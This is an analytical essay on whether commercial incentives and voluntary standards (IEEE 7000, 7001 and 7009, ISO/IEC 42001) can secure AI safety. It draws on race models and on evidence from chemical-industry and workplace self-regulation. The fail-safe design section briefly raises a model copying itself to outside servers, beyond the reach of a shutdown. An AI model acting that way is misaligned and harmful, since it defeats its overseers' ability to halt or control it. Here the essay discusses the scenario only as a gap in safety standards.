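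According to the same analysis, it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. One company may develop a model, another may build an application with it, and a third may deploy that application to users. A victim may have trouble showing which company or user caused the harm, especially since full information about companies' risk management is not public.

Competition makes matters worse because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Countries may face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the direction of these pressures but does not estimate their size. It also observes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is only limited evidence about how effective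 these will be in the long run. Companies therefore do take some precautions that bring no immediate profit, but the extent of this is unclear.

### A race in which everybody fears the disaster

In the arguments so far, companies take too little care largely because the harm falls on others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to show that teams may cut their precautions even when a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, including the one that causes it.

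In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

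Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the least capable team to the most capable.

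Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*, so the change raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). At that point no team benefits from changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

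With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's average payoff is 0.25. If both were forced to choose complete safety, each would win half the time, and the average payoff would double to 0.5. Both teams would benefit from an enforceable safety standard, but without enforcement each would break it.

Armstrong and colleagues work out two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team's capability is public. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

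| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity always increases the danger in the model, because a team that hates losing will accept more risk to win. More teams usually increase it too, because a team in a crowded race is unlikely to win and so has little reason to worry about winning with an unsafe system. But more teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

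More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and a leader that learns its rival is close also cuts them. For example, if the leader of two teams is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, the highest level that doesn't give the other team a reason to overtake it. Publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own (see the last row of the table), but only when enmity is fairly low.

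Rivals meet and talk on standards committees, but they can commit to a safety process without revealing their capabilities, which is the information that may increase risk in the model. Cihon argues that labs could learn something about one another's practices from public commitments to particular standards, without complete openness. In the model, such a commitment to safety would reduce risk if it were credible.

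The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that everyone knows exactly how safety trades off against speed. It also assumes that all the teams dislike each other equally, that they cannot punish a rival later for cutting corners, and that no regulator or customer can reward them for being careful. These strong assumptions make the percentages useless as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that a shared fear of disaster is not enough to make competitors cautious.

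Askell and colleagues question whether being first is an advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better than the pioneer. AI development may also be a race with no end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. That still rewards speed, but less than a winner-take-all race does. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, the drug industry is evidence that a race can be safe when outsiders set minimum safety standards, which is roughly what Cihon would expect.

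### When would the companies' own interests be enough?

The pessimistic argument has good replies. People inside AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe, a visible accident would hurt the whole industry, and safety work often makes a better product. Askell and colleagues identify five factors for cooperation that help show when each reply works.

Let *p* be the chance a lab gives to its rival's following a safety process. Let *a* be what the lab gets if both follow, *b* if it follows alone, *c* if it ignores the process while its rival follows, and *d* if neither follows. It should follow if

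*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Cooperation becomes more likely with high trust (a high *p*), a large shared upside (a high *a*), low exposure (a high *b*), a small advantage from cheating (a low *c*), and a large shared downside (a low *d*). The factors affect one another, so a change in the payoffs can also change how much the labs trust each other. In the original dilemma, *a* is 1, *b* is −1, *c* is 2 and *d* is 0. Following is then worse by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so more trust cannot help unless at least one of the payoffs also changes.

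#### Owners and staff would suffer too

An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, writes that AI developers keep the profits while others bear much of the harm, but that every employee of a developer is also in danger from the recklessness of all the other developers. This comment is not a finding of the study, but it describes the situation well. Employees have a strong reason to want rival companies to be careful, and so to support a common standard, but that does not automatically give their own company a reason to follow it.

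The danger to a company's own people does give it a reason to follow a safety process if its own carelessness causes a large part of that danger. In the two-lab example, following the process saved each lab 2 and cost it 3. If the owners also value the reduction in danger to their own lives at more than 1, the lab should follow the process regardless of what its rival does. This reason is much weaker if they believe that a rival will soon build the same dangerous system anyway, because they would then lose the race by holding back and hardly be any safer.

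Good intentions can also make companies either more or less careful. Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit will generally favour responsible development, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Employees who care about the public may refuse to work on something reckless. But if they are convinced that their competitors are irresponsible and that a competitor's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, they take more risks in the race model, which calls this belief high enmity. In 2018 OpenAI tried to address this by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building highly general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Such a promise reduces enmity only if the company is willing to see some rival as safety-conscious.

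#### One accident could hurt the whole industry

Trout considers how an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, would affect the AI industry's reputation. Customers and politicians might not distinguish between the lab that had the accident and its competitors, a fear familiar to nuclear operators. A careful lab could then lose a great deal because of a careless one.

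Suppose that in the two-lab example each lab loses a further 2 if at least one of them ignores the safety process. If its rival follows the process, a lab now gets 1 by following it and 0 by ignoring it. If the rival ignores the process, the lab gets −3 by following it and −2 by ignoring it. The lab should therefore follow the process if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so, whereas before, trust in the rival made no difference to its best choice. The labs might benefit from a standard with a clear text and public commitments, because it would help them predict what the other will do.

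Getting every company to follow a standard is harder when there are more of them. If there are five labs and one careless lab is enough to ruin the reputation of all, each needs to believe there is a more than 50% chance that the other four will all follow the standard. If their decisions are independent, each of the four has to be at least about 84% likely to follow it. Theoretical work that Trout reviews also finds that reputation becomes a less effective incentive as competition increases, even when companies share one reputation. And accidents affect the industry's reputation only if the public can see them and the industry survives them. A near miss that a lab keeps secret has no effect, and it would be too late to learn from a truly catastrophic first accident.

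#### Safety work can make a better product

A model that reliably does what its user asks is safer in some ways and also easier to sell. If safety work brings in extra revenue, that revenue works like the certificate in the second table. It reduces both what a lab gains by cheating and what it loses by following the standard alone. In that example, any extra revenue above 1 is enough that a lab need not trust its rival at all. When customers can easily switch between products, companies may even compete to be safer, and in some economic models they spend more on safety than is efficient.

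This is probably the strongest reply where it applies, but it applies only to the part of safety that customers experience. Research on reliability might also help prevent a catastrophe, as Cihon hoped when he suggested that product standards could draw money away from unsafe methods. But other precautions, such as isolating a dangerous model during testing or abandoning an expensive training run because of a warning sign, don't give a lab a better product to sell and may delay its release.

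#### Repeated dealings

All these examples assume that the labs decide once, but they make similar decisions for every model, and Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is generally easier when the same companies meet repeatedly. Suppose that in the original dilemma each lab follows the process until the other stops, and then never follows it again. A lab that cheats gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, while a lab that keeps following gets 1 in every round. If each round has a probability *q* of being followed by another, a lab that keeps following expects a total of 1/(1 − *q*), which is more than 2 whenever *q* is above one half.

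This kind of cooperation doesn't require a certificate or a court, but the labs must be able to see when one of them cheats. They must also agree on what counts as cheating, since a company may sincerely think it has done enough. A standard could define cheating, and an audit could detect it. But the labs must also expect many more rounds of competition, and neither a standard nor an audit can create that expectation. If a lab thinks that the next system could put it permanently ahead, or that progress is too fast for its rivals to respond, it has little reason to fear retaliation.

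## What did the early AI product and ethics standards cover, and who wrote them?

When Cihon surveyed the field in January 2019, two international programmes were writing AI standards. IEEE had 14 projects, numbered P7000 to P7013 (the P marks a standard still in preparation), and SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, ran the other programme. If the economic argument is right, AI companies should have joined projects whose standards would help them sell products, and stayed away from those that would mainly protect other people. The later history of these projects is a reasonable test of that argument, although some of the most important facts, such as who follows the standards, are hard to find out.

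### Two programmes in 2019

The IEEE projects came out of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. They covered subjects including privacy, biased algorithms, the data that schools and employers hold, the accuracy of facial recognition and the trustworthiness of news sources. IEEE called the series unique among its standards, most of which are about compatibility, safety and trade.

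IEEE had also just launched an Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems to develop certifications for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. Anyone interested could join a P7000 working group, but only organisations that paid for membership could work on the certification programme. Cihon noted that it was unclear how far outsiders would verify the certificates, and warned that without enforcement they could fail, as other voluntary standards against harm had. The programme is now called CertifAIEd. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) lists it among the ways to verify that an AI system meets a standard, but finds the credibility and scope of such schemes uneven.

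SC 42 had done less by then. One of its four working groups was drafting a vocabulary for AI and a framework for describing machine-learning systems, and two others dealt with big data and with examples of AI in use. The fourth, on trustworthiness, was the closest to safety. It was preparing three technical reports, which inform readers without setting requirements, and was not yet drafting a standard. The reports covered bias, trustworthiness in general, and the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their inputs are unusual or hostile. Cihon still thought SC 42 was the better place for AI researchers to spend their time, because governments write ISO standards into regulations and he could find no regulation that incorporated an IEEE standard.

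He sorted the 14 IEEE projects, the certification programme and SC 42's two drafts into his two-by-two table. He put twelve of the 17 in the network row, where companies should need little enforcement. Only three were enforced process standards, and none of those concerned safety in research. They covered children's data, employees' data and "nudging", the use of AI to steer people's behaviour.

Even twelve may be too high an estimate of how many standards would spread unaided. For example, Cihon counted the project on algorithmic bias as a network standard, but the people a biased system turns down are seldom its buyers.

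### Ethical concerns in design

The first project in the IEEE series became IEEE 7000, which sets out how a design team should deal with ethical questions before it builds a product, such as software that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to see first. The standard describes five processes, and ISO and IEC later reissued its text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

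1. The team describes how the software will work in the hospital and whom it will affect, including patients who never touch it.
2. It asks these people, or others who can speak for them, which values are at stake, and ranks the answers. Fairness between patients might come first and speed second.
3. It turns the values into requirements, such as that a nurse must be able to overrule the software at once.
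4. It looks for ways in which the design could fail those requirements, and changes the design to reduce the risk.
5. Throughout, it keeps records and shares them, so that others can trace a feature of the software back to the value behind it.

IEEE 7000 does not specify how fair the hospital's software has to be. According to Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. Two careful teams could therefore follow every step and build quite different software. The standard governs work inside the company well before a sale, but that work is the design of a product or service.

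IEEE published the standard in September 2021, after about five years of work on the series. ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure, though their software engineering committee, not SC 42, was responsible. The adoption gave an IEEE ethics standard the international standing that Cihon had valued in ISO standards.

The working group had 43 members when it finished, all volunteers whom IEEE did not pay. In the standard's introduction, they appeal mostly to social responsibility, but they also tell companies that the standard can help them "strengthen their value proposition". They seem to have written the standard for professional reasons, while hoping that readers would see a commercial reason to use it.

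### Levels of transparency

P7001 had the harder task of making transparency something an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001* shortly before it became a standard. The draft distinguishes five groups who need to understand a system for different reasons: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) up to 5. An assessor only has to decide whether a system has the feature that a level requires. For robots, the levels for two of the groups are roughly as follows.

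| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| **2** | The manual takes the form of an interactive simulation | A log records sensor readings, commands and movements, with times |
| **3** | The robot can explain what it has just done | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
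| **4** | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| **5** | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

The working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond what most well-designed systems of the time could do, and it did not expect every product to reach them. In one worked example, a company planning a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals decides that accident investigators need level 3. It rejects levels 4 and 5 as unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

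The standard sets a very low minimum. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a good enough manual and no recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that a company should report the level for each group. They leave the choice of level to an assessment of the ethical risks. Customers and regulators who want more than the minimum can use the levels to specify exactly what they require.

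Some of the higher levels do concern development. Certifiers of a system that learns may need to know what was in the training data and where it came from. But the working group left out possible long-term advances, "such as artificial general intelligence or machine consciousness", reasoning that IEEE could update the standard if necessary. Winfield and colleagues also admit that neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, are hard to explain, and that explanations can make people trust a system too much.

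Of the 13 people who wrote this account, nine worked at universities and four at companies, including the Japanese electronics company NEC and the American lender Synchrony Financial. None named an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or DeepMind as an employer. Three of IEEE's own professional societies, for vehicles, transport systems and robotics, sponsored the final standard, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists the standard as published on 4 March 2022 and free to read, which is unusual for a formal standard.

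### Failing safely

The P7009 project covers fail-safe design, which means designing a machine so that a fault leaves it in a condition that does little harm. A delivery robot that loses its cameras can stop where it is, but a drone cannot switch off its motors in midair, so its designers have to plan a controlled landing. In 2019 Cihon identified P7009 as a project that people concerned with the long-term development of AI should watch. He thought it could influence research across many areas of AI, depending on its final scope.

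According to IEEE (2024), the project was authorised in June 2017 and the standard was published in July 2024, so ChatGPT appeared while the group was still drafting. The standard offers methods and tools for building and using fail-safe mechanisms. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* adds that it includes procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving a system that does badly. As with the levels of transparency, someone else has to decide what level is sufficient. The working group based the text partly on published research, and Wallace's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* says the group has made that evidence public. In November 2024 IEEE authorised the same group to begin another project.

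Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, could probably learn something from such methods. For example, they could test whether their staff can halt a training run quickly when a monitoring system breaks down. But a delivery robot has an obvious safe state, and its designers know most of its likely faults. If a model has already copied itself to outside servers, stopping the original does not make anyone safe. A standard for that case would have to cover security and access during training as well as how the system behaves when something breaks.

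### Which companies took part

Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and that none were on the British one. The P7000 groups also had very few volunteers from such organisations, though he based this only on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another. Leading AI firms had founded the Partnership on AI, which also includes other kinds of organisation, to develop best practices instead of formal standards. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing research on standards, but for a future time when it would publish less of its other work.

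Researchers also wrote informal standards. Microsoft's datasheets for datasets, for example, followed a 2018 proposal by one group of researchers. Datasheets cost little and help the engineers who will use the data, so companies have reason to adopt them even without inspections. Participants at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, drew up principles that addressed Cihon's concern much more directly. Under one principle, development teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". About 1,300 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, but signing did not commit them to any particular test or safeguard.

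For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a more recent paper, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. SC 42 now has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But several said some large technology companies had a great deal of influence. One said these companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while people from civil society struggle to find five. A multinational can also place experts on several national committees. Since each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, this can give it more influence than a large delegation in one country.

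By contrast, OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, according to the interviewees. Roberts and Ziosi report two explanations: these companies have no tradition of working in standards bodies, and they have little reason to learn how because their products work well without SC 42's standards. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. The companies instead put their effort into faster-moving groups that publish similar documents, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

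OpenAI's absence fits the distinction between network and enforced standards well. The company quickly adopted MCP, although a rival had designed it, because its products would have been less useful without it. An international standard on bias or risk offered no such benefit. Compatibility is less able to explain the established companies' enthusiasm for SC 42. They may take part because they sell to governments and large businesses, which ask for ISO standards, or because they expect European law to rely on some of the standards it produces.

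This picture depends heavily on what insiders say, and some interviewees had an interest in making their own institutions look good. But very little public data exists on who proposes and drafts standards. IEEE 7000, for instance, lists 43 members without their employers, so we can't tell how many came from AI companies. Roberts and Ziosi's case study was also about fairness in language models, not catastrophic risk.

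### What a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 means

AI companies have a clearer commercial reason to follow ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, than any other SC 42 standard. Like ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, it is a management standard under which companies can get certified. A company first decides which of its activities the standard will cover. It must then adopt a policy on AI, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose measures to deal with them. It must also audit itself regularly and correct any problems it finds.

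An outside auditor reads the company's documents, interviews staff and samples its records to check whether the company follows the standard and its own procedures. The auditor does not measure how dangerous a model is. The standard sets no maximum risk and lets the company choose its own criteria for what is acceptable.

Suppose two labs each find that a model in training can help a novice attack a computer network. One lab's procedure requires it to stop training until it has better security. The other's requires a senior manager to review the finding and record a decision, and the manager decides to carry on. If both labs have assessed the risk and kept proper records, both could pass the audit, and a customer could not tell from the certificates which lab had stopped training. The certificates would still have some value, because it is harder for a company to ignore a danger that somebody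 had to write down.

Roberts and Ziosi give ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of an international AI standard that companies are beginning to use, and cite Anthropic as one of its users. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. How much such a certificate reveals about development risk depends on its scope. If the scope covers only the service that a company sells, the auditor has no reason to look at an unreleased model that the company's researchers use internally. A company could include its training and internal use of models, which would open work that customers cannot see to the audit, but it would still decide how much risk to accept.

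### What the published standards govern

The table sorts eleven documents that either IEEE or ISO and IEC have published, including the main ones on bias, robustness, safety and risk. It is selective, since Schiff's study covers more than 500 AI standards. "TR" means technical report, and "TS" means technical specification, which ISO and IEC can publish before experts fully agree.

| What it governs | Published documents | Number |
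|---|---|---|
| **Terms** | ISO/IEC 22989 (concepts and terminology) | 1 |
| **Properties of products** | IEEE 7001 (transparency), IEEE 7009 (fail-safe design), ISO/IEC TR 24027 (bias), ISO/IEC TS 12791 (treating unwanted bias), ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (robustness), ISO/IEC TR 5469 (functional safety) | 6 |
| **Design and management in companies** | IEEE 7000 (ethical concerns), IEEE 7003 (algorithmic bias), ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management), ISO/IEC 42001 (management system) | 4 |
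| **Safety in research and training specifically** | None | 0 |

The documents on product properties are often less demanding than their titles suggest. Schiff observes that the reports on bias and robustness introduce expectations about performance but often don't set exact numerical thresholds. Sometimes there is a good reason to leave thresholds out. Roberts and Ziosi describe an American rule of thumb that treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. One of their interviewees said a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Experts on an international committee can agree more easily on how to measure bias than on how much to allow.

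Cihon predicted the empty last row. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a wider review, similarly finds that standards bodies concentrated first on terminology and then on management, and more on AI in general than on the safety of the most capable systems. SC 42, like the rest of ISO, waits for evidence of market demand, so a risk that no buyer asks about can easily go without a proposed standard.

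But commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. The volunteers who wrote IEEE 7001 had no obvious commercial reason to leave out artificial general intelligence, but they did so even though IEEE's ethics initiative had published a paper on the safety of such systems in 2017. They chose to write about machines they could describe and test. Committees also work slowly. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, and Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave the newest technical questions to more agile groups.

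Lack of knowledge does not justify every gap, however. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged that methods for interpreting what happens inside a model needed more basic research before anyone could standardise them, but it listed incident response and recovery plans among the topics that were ready. A standard on how a lab should respond when a model gets out of control during training would still be difficult to write, but it would not require a complete understanding of neural networks.

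IEEE's volunteers wrote several ethics standards whose main purpose is to protect people other than the buyer, without much help from leading AI companies. We would expect few such standards if only commercial incentives mattered. Professional conscience, academic interest and perhaps reputation were enough to get them written, but as far as anyone can tell, the standards are not widely used. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards in general, and no public dataset records which companies follow which standard. Companies have to decide whether to delay a product or a training run to meet a standard, and the engineers who volunteer to write one can't make that decision for them.

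## Has industry self-regulation reduced harm in other fields?

Companies in other industries have adopted safety and environmental standards that no law required, and economists have measured the effects of some of the older ones. Some programmes seem to have reduced harm, but members of at least one may have polluted more than they would have if they had not joined.

The effect of self-regulation is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join a programme. Suppose a programme has no effect, but well-run factories join because they already meet its requirements. Members will then have fewer accidents than non-members, and the programme will look successful. If badly run factories join instead because they need good publicity, it will look harmful. Researchers call this a selection effect, and any study of a voluntary programme needs a way to remove it.

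### Responsible Care and pollution

The best-studied case is Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, people hardly distinguished one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main trade association responded by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

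The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no amount of harm that a company had to prevent. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but by no set amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules also limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other.

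The programme could still have worked by embarrassing executives whose companies lagged behind their peers, or by helping companies teach each other cheap ways to reduce waste. But a careless company could also join to hide among careful ones, or adopt the codes on paper and do little. If it then had an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) connects these problems to the fact that the whole industry, not just the company responsible, often suffers when self-regulation fails.

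To find out which effect was stronger, King and Lenox used data on the toxic chemical emissions that US factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They counted a facility as dirty if it emitted more than this, even if its total emissions were small.

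The companies that took part in 1990 were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than their size and business would predict. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But improvement sped up mostly among non-members, whose annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with less than 2 for members.

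This comparison does not fully solve the selection problem, because members may have had plants that were harder to clean up. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between companies. Members still improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test could detect an effect only through companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weak evidence that it slowed them down.

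Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt with selection differently. They looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not itself affect pollution at the plant they are studying. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives an example in which local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and its membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner than similar plants of non-members, the programme is probably the reason.

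Among 3,278 plants observed between 1988 and 2001, a company's membership in the self-regulation program raised its plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline. This may be because membership protected companies from outside pressure to improve.

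The exact figure is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found an average effect that was not statistically different from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The results in both versions make a large benefit unlikely. The method also assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between plants of the same company. If Dow's new equipment in New Jersey led it to improve the Louisiana plant too, the programme would look better than it was, so such spread cannot explain the bad result.

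### The same programme and accidents

Responsible Care also had codes on plant safety, and the evidence on these codes is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

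The researchers again suspected that riskier companies had joined. To correct for this, they used as an instrument the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company with a large share already had to install expensive controls, so joining a programme that also asked for less pollution cost it little extra. The rules themselves probably did not affect accidents much, because burning off a dangerous gas before it leaves the plant should do little to stop a worker falling or a tank exploding. This let the researchers estimate how many accidents members' plants would have had without the programme.

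| Accidents per 100 member plants each year | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All recorded accidents** | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| **Accidents related to process safety or the codes** | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| **Fatal accidents** | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A 69% fall in accidents would be remarkable for a programme without inspectors, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The first two reductions are significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. The second row of the table also cannot be literally right, because accidents related to process safety or the codes are a subset of all recorded accidents, and there cannot be 6.70 of them when the total is 4.31. The researchers estimated the rows separately, and the contradiction suggests that the estimates are very imprecise. The first row also implies that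 members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants if their companies had not joined, so the companies that joined would have to have been very different from those that did not.

When the researchers instead matched members' plants to similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. At $26 million in property damage per accident, that would still save the 1,037 member plants about $180 million a year.

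Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution partly to who bears the cost. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, exposes it to claims and raises its insurance premiums. Emissions drift away, and since the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, releasing less of them did not necessarily save the company money. Accidents were also cheaper to prevent. Executives who had to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings might give safety more attention, and workers had their own reasons to cooperate, whereas reducing pollution often required new equipment.

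The two studies cannot separate these explanations, because safety had both the larger private benefit and the lower cost. On either explanation, companies kept the promises that already served their interests, much as Cihon's distinction between network and enforced standards would predict. But the safety finding may not extend to catastrophes. The study counted deaths and hospital admissions in ordinary industrial accidents, where the employer bears much of the cost. It provides almost no evidence about another Bhopal, where most of the victims would live outside the factory and the damage might exceed what the company could pay.

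### What outside certification adds

A management standard can do better than Responsible Care did in its early years. Like Responsible Care, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 sets no limit on pollution, but outside auditors normally check certified facilities every year.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution laws, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. On average, regulators listed a facility as breaking the rules in 11.4% of months in 2000 and 2001, or a little under three months out of 24. Certification reduced this share by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months, though the plausible range is wide, from about a week to three and a half months.

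To deal with selection, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to join, using its size, earlier violations, inspections, neighbourhood and state laws, and then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for that likelihood. The correction relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its decision to join but do not directly affect whether it breaks the law. They defend this assumption by arguing that US air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping instead of amounts of pollution. That is debatable, since a dirtier plant probably has more equipment that can fail an inspection, but they report that the result does not depend on the assumption.

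They suggest that facilities make the effort because the certificate brings a good reputation that outsiders lack, as in the example of the two labs. In the study's interviews, all nine environmental regulators recognised the standard as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard". The plant managers were less sure that consumers had heard of it. Much of the reward for joining a private programme may therefore have come from the government officials who inspected the plants.

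Compliance with the law is also a modest test, because the law had already set the requirements and the standard only helped companies meet them. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) goes further and finds that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. Other research on ISO 14001 has had mixed results.

The evidence on workplace injuries is stronger because researchers could follow the same workplaces before and after certification. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, by combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. Workplaces that became certified already had fewer injuries than comparable ones before certification, so comparing the two groups only afterwards would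 have exaggerated the standard's effect.

The researchers therefore matched each certified workplace with others that resembled it, and compared how injuries changed in both groups. Suppose two similar factories each have 10 injuries a year. Injuries then fall to 7 at the one that gets certified and to 8.75 at the other. The second factory shows what would probably have happened at the first without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the difference between 8.75 and 7, a reduction of 20%. The study found the same percentage reduction for injuries and illnesses as a whole. The method can still go wrong if something else changed at the same time. For example, a factory may hire an excellent safety manager who both reduces injuries and applies for the certificate.

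Buyers can use an OHSAS 18001 certificate to identify a safer workplace, whether the standard made it safer or safer workplaces were more likely to apply. For a government deciding whether to rely on the standard, only the estimate of how much harm it prevents matters. Workplace injuries are also an easy case for self-regulation, because they cost employers money and happen often enough to be counted.

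Responsible Care eventually moved in the same direction when the association made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The bad results on pollution predate that change, so they do not show how the later programme performed.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

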